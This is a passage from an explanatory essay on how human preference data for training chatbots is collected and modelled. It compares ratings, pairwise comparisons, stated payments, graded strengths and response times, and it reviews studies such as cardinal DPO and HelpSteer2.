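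Random slips can't explain these results. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which everyone has one true preference and makes random errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, the results would require p(1 − p) to be about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no error rates fit. The students weren't indifferent either, since they described their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't.

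The reversals happen because someone setting a price starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss. People usually adjust too little, so starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, larger prizes raised the price of the long shot but had almost no effect on choices, while larger losses affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported from Las Vegas that the reversals also appeared with real money at stake and among casino patrons.

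*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) tested whether people's valuations of bets depend on the unit they answer in. When about 150 people stated the sure amount of money that would be as good as each bet, they valued the risky bets more highly, although they tended to choose the safe ones. When they instead stated an equally good probability of winning, they valued the safe bets more highly, and the overall reversal between valuations and choices disappeared. The same thing happened in a separate experiment on delayed payments.

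The 1971 study is weaker evidence about rating chatbot answers than it might seem, because the students set prices for the bets rather than rating them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites it as a study in which people chose A but rated B higher on a numerical scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier research had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness behaved like choices and depended mainly on the probabilities. A scale from 1 to 7 doesn't share a unit with any feature of a chatbot's answer, so it gives raters no obvious reason to overweight any one feature.

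### Judging together or alone

Another effect applies to ratings more directly, because annotators usually rate one answer at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

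Everyone named a price, so the reversal came from whether people saw the dictionaries together or separately. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see the two dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number of entries, which matters more than the cover. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students explained a reversal similarly, saying that a bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

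Omissions in chatbot answers, like the number of entries, are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose one reply to the tenant is warm and well written but doesn't mention the deadline for disputing the deduction, while another is drier but gives the deadline. An annotator who rates the replies separately and doesn't know there is a deadline could give the warm one a 6 and the dry one a 5. Seeing both together, the same annotator can notice what is missing and choose the dry one.

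Bansal and colleagues also had people score both answers side by side, and the order of these scores conflicted with the order of the separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. So showing the answers together, with the same scale, produced about as much conflict as switching from ratings to rankings. This fits Hsee's explanation but isn't strong support for it, because the researchers didn't repeat the separate scoring to see how often those scores would conflict with one another.

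Even when every judgment is a comparison, it matters which answers are compared. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) had people and AI models compare answers to different prompts. Some of these comparisons paired an answer that had won its original comparison with one that had lost. People and models preferred the earlier winner in some cases and the earlier loser in others. This makes sense, since an answer can win just because the other one was terrible.

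### Extra weight for the most important feature

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described a different effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one of their problems, people considered two road safety programmes:

| | Deaths per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two thirds of the people who chose between the two programmes picked X, which saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Other people saw the table without the cost of X and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Nearly all of them wrote less than $55 million, which implies that they would prefer Y if X cost $55 million. The people who chose gave most weight to lives, the feature they considered most important. Filling in a cost required people to trade lives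 against money, and they gave money more weight than the people who chose did.

A similar shift could reverse judgments of chatbot answers. Suppose an annotator would give one answer 7 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and another 5 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. If the annotator weighs the two qualities equally when giving an overall score, the second answer wins by 5.5 to 5. If the annotator puts three quarters of the weight on accuracy when choosing between them, the first wins by 6 to 5.25. This would fit the claim by Bansal and colleagues that people care more about accuracy when they compare. It would not fit their "peeling" example, where rankers forgave the answer that broke more of the rules. Tversky and colleagues compared choosing with filling in a number, not with rating, so the idea that people spread their attention more evenly when scoring from 1 to 7 than when choosing is still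 a guess.

### Which answer is the true preference?

One view is that neither rankings nor ratings show a person's true preferences, because people partly form their preferences while answering. Slovic called this the construction of preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply it to AI training. They describe a participant in the PRISM dataset who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which thought came to mind. Another participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person had no real opinion of the reply, so a better question would not have uncovered one.

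In PRISM, about 20% of near-identical pairs scored by the same person had scores at least 15 points apart. PRISM examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and attributed 25 to a lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Some of the smaller gaps may come from imprecise clicking, because participants used a slider with hidden numbers. All of these comparisons are between ratings, so they show that answers are unstable but not that the format changes them.

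Ghafouri and colleagues think developers can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But they argue that even a good statistical model of noise wouldn't handle the remaining inconsistency, because it would treat a person with no opinion like a person whose opinion depends on the wording. The second person's answers still contain information about what they value.

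If questions help to form preferences, developers can also use them to influence the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) recommends this. It reports that training people and changing the question can bring their choices closer to the preference model that the training method assumes. This should make the reward model more accurate, but if people have simply learned to answer in the developer's terms, the better fit isn't evidence that those terms are right.

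Sometimes, though, people come to regard one of their conflicting answers as a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences with real money at stake. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed how to exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, buying that back at their own low price, and repeating the cycle. Two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected their true feelings. The experimenter was pushing the students to change, however. Asking annotators to reconsider conflicting answers, without pressing them, would be a better way to find out which one they stand by than assuming that one format is always right.

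Another view is that the format should match how people will use the output. Most users see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers should better predict how satisfied they will be. If an app shows two drafts and lets the user pick, comparisons are closer to real use. This rule is sensible for predicting what users will like, but less convincing for deciding what is good for them, because users who see only one answer miss the same omissions as annotators who see only one. The tenant, for example, may like the warm reply and not learn about the deadline it omitted until the deadline has passed.

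## What do rankings leave out about how much people care?

When an annotator picks answer A over answer B, the choice doesn't show how much better A is or whether either answer is good enough to use. If a tenant asks a legal question, for example, the annotator might prefer A slightly because it adds a letter the tenant could have written anyway, or strongly because B gets the law wrong.

A ranking can show whether an answer is acceptable if it includes a suitable reference point. For example, a developer could add "no answer" to the list. An annotator who ranks A above it and C below it thinks A is worth sending but C isn't. Health researchers similarly use being dead as a reference point when they value states of health. Strength of preference is harder to recover from a ranking, and without it developers may train the wrong model.

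### When counting wins picks the wrong model

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on three prompts. The careful model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the polished model has better spelling and style on the other two. The polished model wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, the careful model is far better, by 100 to 0.4.

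This example comes from Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, who prove that no training method can always find the best available model using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts, with the careful model better on one and the polished model better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the careful model overall, and the other prefers the polished one.
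3. Both developers would give exactly the same comparisons. A method that uses only those comparisons must give both the same model, so it gives one of them the wrong model.

More comparisons don't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer can compare any two models and that these preferences are transitive, continuous and "independent", meaning that mixing both models with the same third model never changes which is better. Together, these assumptions let the developer value a model by adding up the values of its answers. Their proposed remedy depends on these assumptions, but the impossibility doesn't depend much on them, since allowing preferences that violate them would only make the problem harder.

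The result also requires that no available model be best on every prompt, because comparisons would be enough to identify such a model. To check whether trade-offs between prompts occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples through a DPO training run and found that the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of them. This suggests that training sacrifices some prompts for others, although some of those increases could come from overfitting rather than a conflict between prompts.

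The theorem uses "ordinal" in a narrow sense. "Which of these two models do you prefer overall?" is also an ordinal question, and the answer would settle which one to choose. Whitfill and Slocum don't rely on such questions because someone might need weeks to decide between two large models. The problem therefore comes partly from what people are asked to compare. Ordinary ratings don't necessarily solve it, because an annotator might give 7 out of 7 to both a perfectly spelled email and a correct answer about a drug overdose.

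### Can the share of wins show strength?

The usual reply is that developers can infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often people choose it, as in Thurstone's work and the Bradley-Terry model.

Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a percentage. A reward model can reduce this problem by learning from similar pairs. If annotators usually prefer answers that include a draft letter, the model can estimate how often they do without seeing any pair twice. But Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the estimated strength of the preference then depends entirely on the model generalising correctly.

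A more serious objection is that rankings don't show how much people care about a difference. Nearly everyone will choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, and nearly everyone will also choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical answer with one. Because the better answer wins about equally often in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value.

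More data wouldn't fix this. In the example of the careful and polished models, the medical improvement is worth 500 times as much as a stylistic one. If the stylistic improvement has a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.2, people choose the better answer 55% of the time. The medical gap would then have to be 100, so people would choose the dangerous answer less than once in 10⁴³ tries. Even with a gap of 10, they would choose it only about once in 22,000 tries, and careless clicks are far more common than that.

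The share of wins also depends on how easy the difference is to see. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* proposes that a comparison gets easier as the difference in value grows, but harder as the options' features become less alike. It is easiest when one option is at least as good in every way. A spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer is therefore very easy to judge, even if it matters little. Two long medical answers may differ in tone, length and detail as well as safety, so people could be split over them even when the safety difference matters a great deal.

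### What pairwise data can recover

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) does not assume that hidden scores exist. It shows that the preference information in a set of comparisons is just the probability, for each prompt and pair of answers, that one answer beats the other. The Bradley-Terry model can match those probabilities only if the odds multiply. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 6 to 1 that A beats C.

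One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing answers for each prompt independently. The score that training recovers is then

score = log(frequency among winners / frequency among losers)

If an answer makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of how much anyone cared about the wins.

The condition can fail badly, such as when a developer creates the winning answers by editing the losing ones. Training then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The learned gaps between scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was right and 6.6 points when it was wrong. More data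 reduces the error but can't remove the part caused by the wrong model.

The choice of pairs also affects how well a model learns the order. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from UltraFeedback. The models trained on the two safety datasets got 74% and 75% of the test pairs right, compared with 82% for the model trained on UltraFeedback's own comparisons. The safety datasets had produced large gaps between scores but contained too few comparisons relevant to the test.

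### When some people care more than others

The medical example involves one developer and several prompts, but a similar problem arises with one prompt and many users. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a reply in ornate English, valuing it at 0.2 and the plain version at 0. The other 30% are learning English and can't follow the ornate reply, so they value it at 0 and the plain one at 1. On average, users value the plain reply at 0.30 and the ornate one at 0.14.

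Now suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(x over y) = σ(k × (value of x − value of y))

Here *k* measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. If *k* is 5, people in the larger group choose the ornate reply 73% of the time, and the learners choose the plain one 99% of the time. The ornate reply wins 51% of all comparisons, so a method that picks the reply with the most wins will choose it, even though its average value is less than half that of the plain reply.

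Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this loss distortion. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

When *k* is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable value. When *k* is 10, it is about 5. The worst case gets worse as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better option doesn't show how much better it is. Thurstone needed people to choose inconsistently for the same reason.

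If one person compared the same pairs many times, the Bradley-Terry model could recover that person's values, apart from a constant. But developers usually have a few answers from each of many people, and averaging those people's choice probabilities doesn't give the choice probability of a person with average values. The S-shaped curve that converts values into choice probabilities gives strong preferences too little extra weight. In the example, the learners care five times as much as the majority, but their preferred answer leads by 99 percentage points, only about twice the majority's 46.

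The choice of training method still matters. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least roughly *k*. When it also has to keep the model close to the original, as developers usually require, the distortion can grow exponentially with *k*, and some ways of sampling the pairs can make it unlimited. DPO does equally badly in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to do as well as possible against any rival in head-to-head comparisons. It would also choose the ornate reply, but its distortion is only about *k*/2, close to the theoretical minimum, with or without the requirement to stay close to the original.

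These are worst cases and were not measured on real chatbots. The analysis also assumes that everyone's values lie on a shared scale from 0 to 1, so one person's 0.2 counts as much as another's. This assumption is standard in research on voting, but a developer can't check it by collecting comparisons.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Annotators still put the answers in order, and then enter an amount. The training method, which Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO, uses the loss

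loss = (β log(ratio for the better answer) − β log(ratio for the worse answer) − payment)²

As in DPO, each ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its original one. Ordinary DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the two answers grows, while this loss is lowest when the gap equals the payment. If an annotator would pay 1 for A over B and 20 for B over C, the model should learn a gap between B and C that is 20 times as large as the gap between A and B. Under the assumptions described earlier, the reinforcement learning version of this method always finds the best available model if it has accurate payments for every possible pair.

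Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave payment amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Each pair in the training data had only one annotator. The annotators said adding an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing, though Whitfill and Slocum describe this as anecdotal. In a typical high-payment pair, the worse reply to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a typical low-payment pair, both replies explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

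In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which whole model they preferred. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and ordinary DPO 83%, counting either choice as correct when the annotator was indifferent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The annotator seems to have been indifferent in 12 of these, and cardinal DPO was right in 32 of the other 36. So the payments contained useful information about strength of preference, but they changed the result in only 12% of cases, and counting wins was usually good enough. Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result would probably be somewhat weaker in a fresh test.

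They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the annotator's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

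(Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the importance of each difference and whether it was about substance or style.)

Cardinal DPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as intended. But random guessing would match the annotators' choices half the time, so neither model had learned much about those choices. The 55% relative improvement on Arena-Hard is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

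The benefit also varied greatly with β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, payment-weighted agreement was 76% for cardinal DPO and 47% for DPO. At 0.25, the figures were 28% and 23%, both far below chance. Cardinal DPO did at least as well as DPO on these overall measures at every setting, but results this unstable are weak evidence about how much it would help a modern model.

Cardinal DPO had a larger advantage over DPO in a simulation where a reward model supplied exact differences in value. Its average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Human payments are much noisier, so the simulation shows how much accurate information about preference strength could help, rather than the gain to expect from annotators' data.

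### What the payments measure

Whitfill and Slocum also compared how well the two methods predicted payments held out of training. The model trained on payments had a 56% lower squared error than the one trained on choices. If the payments had been pure noise, training on them shouldn't have helped like this. But the test uses more payments from the same small group, so it favours the model trained on payments, much as Bansal and colleagues' reward models did better when tested in the format they were trained on. If the annotators all overvalued long answers, a model that learned to do the same would score well. A fairer test would use another measure of importance, such as how much each mistake harmed users.

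Agreement between annotators was also modest, at about 67% on a small set of shared pairs. If this figure refers to choices, where chance would give 50%, the annotators often disagreed even about which answer deserved a payment.

The annotators in this study named prices but didn't actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research which found that real and hypothetical payments don't usually differ greatly, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. The annotators also wouldn't receive the better answer or suffer from the medical error. It is much harder to say what a stranger would pay to avoid a wrong dose than to name a price for a better holiday photo.

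A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. A rich annotator might offer $50 for a nicer tone, while a poor one offers $5 to remove a dangerous mistake. Whitfill and Slocum assume each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person, and they divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation to make different people comparable. This stops rich annotators from dominating but also removes real differences in how much people care. Suppose one annotator offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements, and another offers $10, $20 and $30. After the adjustment, their payments are identical, whether the second person is ten times richer or cares ten times as much.

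This may be acceptable for a developer who only wants to know which prompts matter more. It is more worrying when the aim is to weigh different users' interests, such as those of the English learners in the earlier example. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget that annotators divide between improvements. That would remove the effect of income, but it would give everyone the same total influence, however much they have at stake.

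### Choices with a strength attached

Developers can avoid money by asking annotators to say how much better the winner is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". They then have to decide what each grade means for training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common approaches:

| Grade | Margin (Llama 2) | Weight (HelpSteer2) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% |
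| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 65% |

A margin makes training push the two scores further apart. A weight multiplies the loss, so a strong preference counts for more when it conflicts with other preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target probability of 95% corresponds to a score gap of 2.9, 85% to 1.7, 75% to 1.1 and 65% to 0.6.

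In each case, the developer chooses the numbers. Under the HelpSteer2 weights, the careful model would win 3 to 2 if the medical improvement were graded "significantly better" and the two stylistic ones "slightly better". With four stylistic improvements, it would lose 4 to 3, even though the medical improvement would still be worth far more (100 versus 0.8). Recent methods still have this problem. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the grades as equally spaced by default.

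*Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids this choice by learning the boundaries, and reward models trained this way predicted about 85% of grades to within one level. That is a generous test, because a prediction of "slightly better" would count as correct if the annotator had chosen "better" or a tie. Learned boundaries also can't separate pairs that received the same grade. "Significantly better" is the top grade, so it covers both a much clearer explanation and a life-saving correction.

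Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether grading the strength of each preference helps. Their method sorts each annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two responses follow the same order. It doesn't assume that one grade is worth two or three times another. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked every preference as slight or clear. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, adding these grades improved the score by only 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

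Measuring strength by agreement between the four annotators worked better, gaining 3 points. It also matched the ordinary method's RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But most datasets don't have four judgments per pair, and agreement has the same weakness as the share of wins, since annotators can all agree about a difference that matters little, such as an obvious spelling mistake.

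People may be able to judge how strong their preferences are, despite the weak result for stated strength. The two grades were coarse, and the method could learn from them only when the same annotator had used both. In the robot studies in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, the system learned more overall from a finer scale of strength than from three-way choices, though not in every experiment.

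### Which difference is bigger?

Another approach is to compare the differences themselves. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a person two preferences and asking which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

s(A) − s(B) > s(C) − s(D)

Because the two pairs can come from different prompts, a developer can ask whether correcting the medical advice is a bigger improvement than tidying the spelling. This is the information missing in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. The result is still only a ranking, but it ranks the differences between answers instead of the answers themselves.

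One such answer shows that 100 is more than 0.2, not that it is 500 times as much. To measure the sizes of the steps between answers, the developer needs a chain of comparisons. If someone judges the step from D to C equal to the step from C to B, the step from D to B is twice as large as either. Such judgments provide the test for equal intervals that Stevens required. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these comparisons fix the scores apart from the choice of zero and unit. Because the zero is still arbitrary, the scores wouldn't show whether an answer is acceptable.

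For training, Chittepu and colleagues use the weaker preference as a margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap for the stronger preference − gap for the weaker preference)

If the current gap is 3 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker one, the loss is 0.13. If both gaps are 1, the loss is 0.69, and training widens the gap for the stronger preference. The method holds the weaker preference's gap fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference and teaching the model to prefer D to C.

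In tests with Llama models, this method produced better answers than ordinary DPO and DPO with fixed margins. One version also predicted which answer won about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. But AI models supplied all the judgments of strength, either through scores in the UltraFeedback dataset or through direct answers. When an AI model answered the new question directly, the generated answers improved, but the predictions did not. These tests don't show whether people can answer the question reliably.

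In *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), people see two pairs, say which is easier to judge, and give a preference only for that pair. This lets them avoid the closest calls, and the developer learns which pair probably has the larger difference. On tasks where robots move or handle objects, the paper reports faster learning and questions that people found easier to answer.

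Asking people which pair is easier to judge works best when clearer differences are also more important, which is plausible for a robot that either walks or falls over. In chatbot answers, a spelling mistake is easier to spot than a subtle medical error, so this method could treat the spelling mistake as more important. Asking which improvement matters more avoids this problem, but people have to read four answers instead of two, which could take twice as long when the answers are long.

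### Timing the choice

Developers can also record how long each choice takes, which costs annotators no extra effort. People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model of this, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If *r* is the difference in value and the threshold is 1, the model predicts

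P(choosing the better option) = σ(2r)

average time = tanh(r) / r

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. The time doesn't include reading.

| Difference in value | Better option chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | Over 99.9999% | 0.125 |

People make nearly the same choices when the difference is 4 as when it is 8, but on average they take half as long to choose when it is 8. In the model, the strength of a preference is the gap between the share of people who chose the better option and the share who chose the worse one, divided by the average time. For a difference of 2, this is (0.982 − 0.018) / 0.48, or about 2.

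Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of reward model, the error from choices alone grows exponentially as differences in value get larger, while the error from their method, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar theory to argue that response times could help a model adapt to new people, which choices alone can't always do. Sawarni and colleagues' experiments also supported their method, but used response times simulated from the same psychological model that the method assumes.

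Real response times have been less useful. In the MultiPref test by Kaufmann and colleagues, they didn't improve the reward model, even though the method compared each annotator's times only with that person's other times. The recorded times probably included the work of grading and explaining each preference, which annotators also had to do. Times might help more with a simpler task, but developers would still need to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading.

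Response times may also be misleading for some of the most important pairs. An annotator who notices a spelling mistake can choose in a second, but checking whether a drug dose is safe might take several minutes. The method would treat that delay as a sign that the annotator hardly cared which answer was right.

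## When is it worth asking for both?

Most of the work of judging a long answer is reading it. An annotator who has read two replies to the tenant and picked one can score both without rereading them, so the scores may take only a few extra seconds. They are worth collecting if they add information the choice doesn't provide, such as whether either reply is good enough to send. The choice is still useful because it can separate two replies that would both get a 5.

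### Putting both on one scale

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, describe a model called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings) that learns from both at once. It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item. Suppose people either choose the better of two items or give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With suitable scaling, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and so do the thumbs-up ratings, with the neutral item as the opponent:

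P(thumbs-up for A) = σ(s(A) − t)

where t is the score of the neutral item. If the tenant's answers score 2, 1 and −1 and t is 0, A gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time, B 73% and C 27%. The model estimates t along with the other scores, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how good an item must be to earn a thumbs-up. An item that scores above t is one that people tend to approve of.

For scales with more steps, the probability of an answer r is proportional to

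f(r) × exp(r × gap)

Here the gap is the difference in score from the other item, or from the neutral one, and f(r) describes how often people would give each judgment r if the gap were zero. Suppose "bad", "neutral" and "good" count as −½, 0 and ½ and are equally likely at a gap of zero. Answer A, two points above neutral, then has a 66.5% chance of being rated "good", 24.5% "neutral" and 9% "bad".

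Fageot and colleagues prove that raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to the neutral item. They also prove that, when answers have a limited range, changing one answer can move the scores by only a bounded amount, which limits the damage from a careless annotator.

SCoRa has a single neutral point, though, so it doesn't account for some annotators being stricter than others. It also assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same hidden scores. That assumption fails if an annotator rates the warm reply higher but chooses the dry one after seeing both. SCoRa's scores would then be a compromise between the ratings and the comparisons, and more data wouldn't show which to use.

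### When mixing helped in simulations

The researchers tested SCoRa in simulations, without human participants. They made up true scores for 100 items, generated answers from the model, and measured how closely the estimated scores correlated with the true ones. In the first test, a rating used as much of the budget as a comparison, the program picked pairs at random, and all items counted equally. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix worked about equally well at every budget from 10 to 100,000 answers. Comparisons alone did slightly better, so mixing brought no gain.

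The researchers then looked for a realistic setting in which mixing would help, and changed several things:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- Mistakes about the best items counted far more than mistakes about the rest.
- A few items were much better or worse than all the others.
- The program collected ratings first, then mostly compared items that had scored well.

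Mixing the two formats did best in all the tests. The gain was largest when ratings were yes-or-no, comparisons cost eight times as much as ratings, and items belonged to five known groups. With a budget of 100,000 units, the correlation rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. How the budget was split hardly mattered, as long as each format got at least 10%.

Ratings are good for quickly finding promising items, but two excellent items will both get a thumbs-up nearly every time. Comparing them directly can show which is better. Comparisons could also be used for the first round of sorting, but when researchers tested this separately, starting with ratings still gave the best result.

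These conditions are unusual. Comparing rarely takes people close to eight times as much effort as rating. In a study by White and colleagues, comparing robot clips took 1.6 times as long as rating them. Some people have even compared paintings faster than they rated them. The budget was also very large, enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, or 500 of each plus 6,250 comparisons. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that getting several independent ratings of one item from the same user seems unrealistic.

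The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. An item's weight in the correlation grew exponentially with its true score, so an item that scored 10 counted about 22,000 times as much as one that scored 0. The best item would usually outweigh all the others combined. Under the paper's formula, any method that gave this item a positive score should get a correlation close to 1, so the figure of 0.6 probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

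Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) combined reward models trained on six kinds of feedback. On one simulated walking task, the combination did no better than the average single type, and early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, late 2024), a study from NVIDIA, is the best-known test with human judgments. Earlier datasets usually had either ratings or comparisons, so nobody could tell whether a reward model was better because of the format or because of better data. This study collected both for the same prompts and answers. Annotators first scored each of two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, and explained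 why. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

The two formats mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them, though annotators gave both in one sitting, as in *PRISM-X*. The comparisons still added information, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

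Filtering raised the weighted kappa of the preferences from 0.489 to 0.878. The researchers removed outlying answers, pairs with wide disagreement, and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
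|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well, as long as training used the strength of each preference. To combine them, the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings and then continued training it on the weighted comparisons. They then moved the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them, trying many step sizes, and raised its score to 94.1.

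Combining ratings and comparisons scored only 0.7 points higher than ratings alone, which could be chance, since a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, because no model went through two stages with only one kind of data. Adding comparisons didn't improve the rating-trained model at all when training ignored how strong each preference was.

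The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for filtering data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

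Deriving comparisons from ratings is a poor substitute for asking people which answer they prefer. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on differences between ratings did worse than those trained on directly stated preferences, probably because the ratings don't show which of two equally rated answers someone prefers.

For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the group put more effort into comparisons. The dataset has over 40,000 pairs with graded choices and short reasons, more than four times as many as before. It covers programming and 13 languages besides English. A companion dataset has written feedback on the same answers, each piece beginning with a verbal rating such as "mostly helpful". The researchers also stopped using RewardBench, because the top models were scoring above 95% and formatting gave away the answers to some questions. The 2024 scores are therefore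 a poor guide to how much combining the formats would help a current reward model.

### Minimum standards, then a comparison

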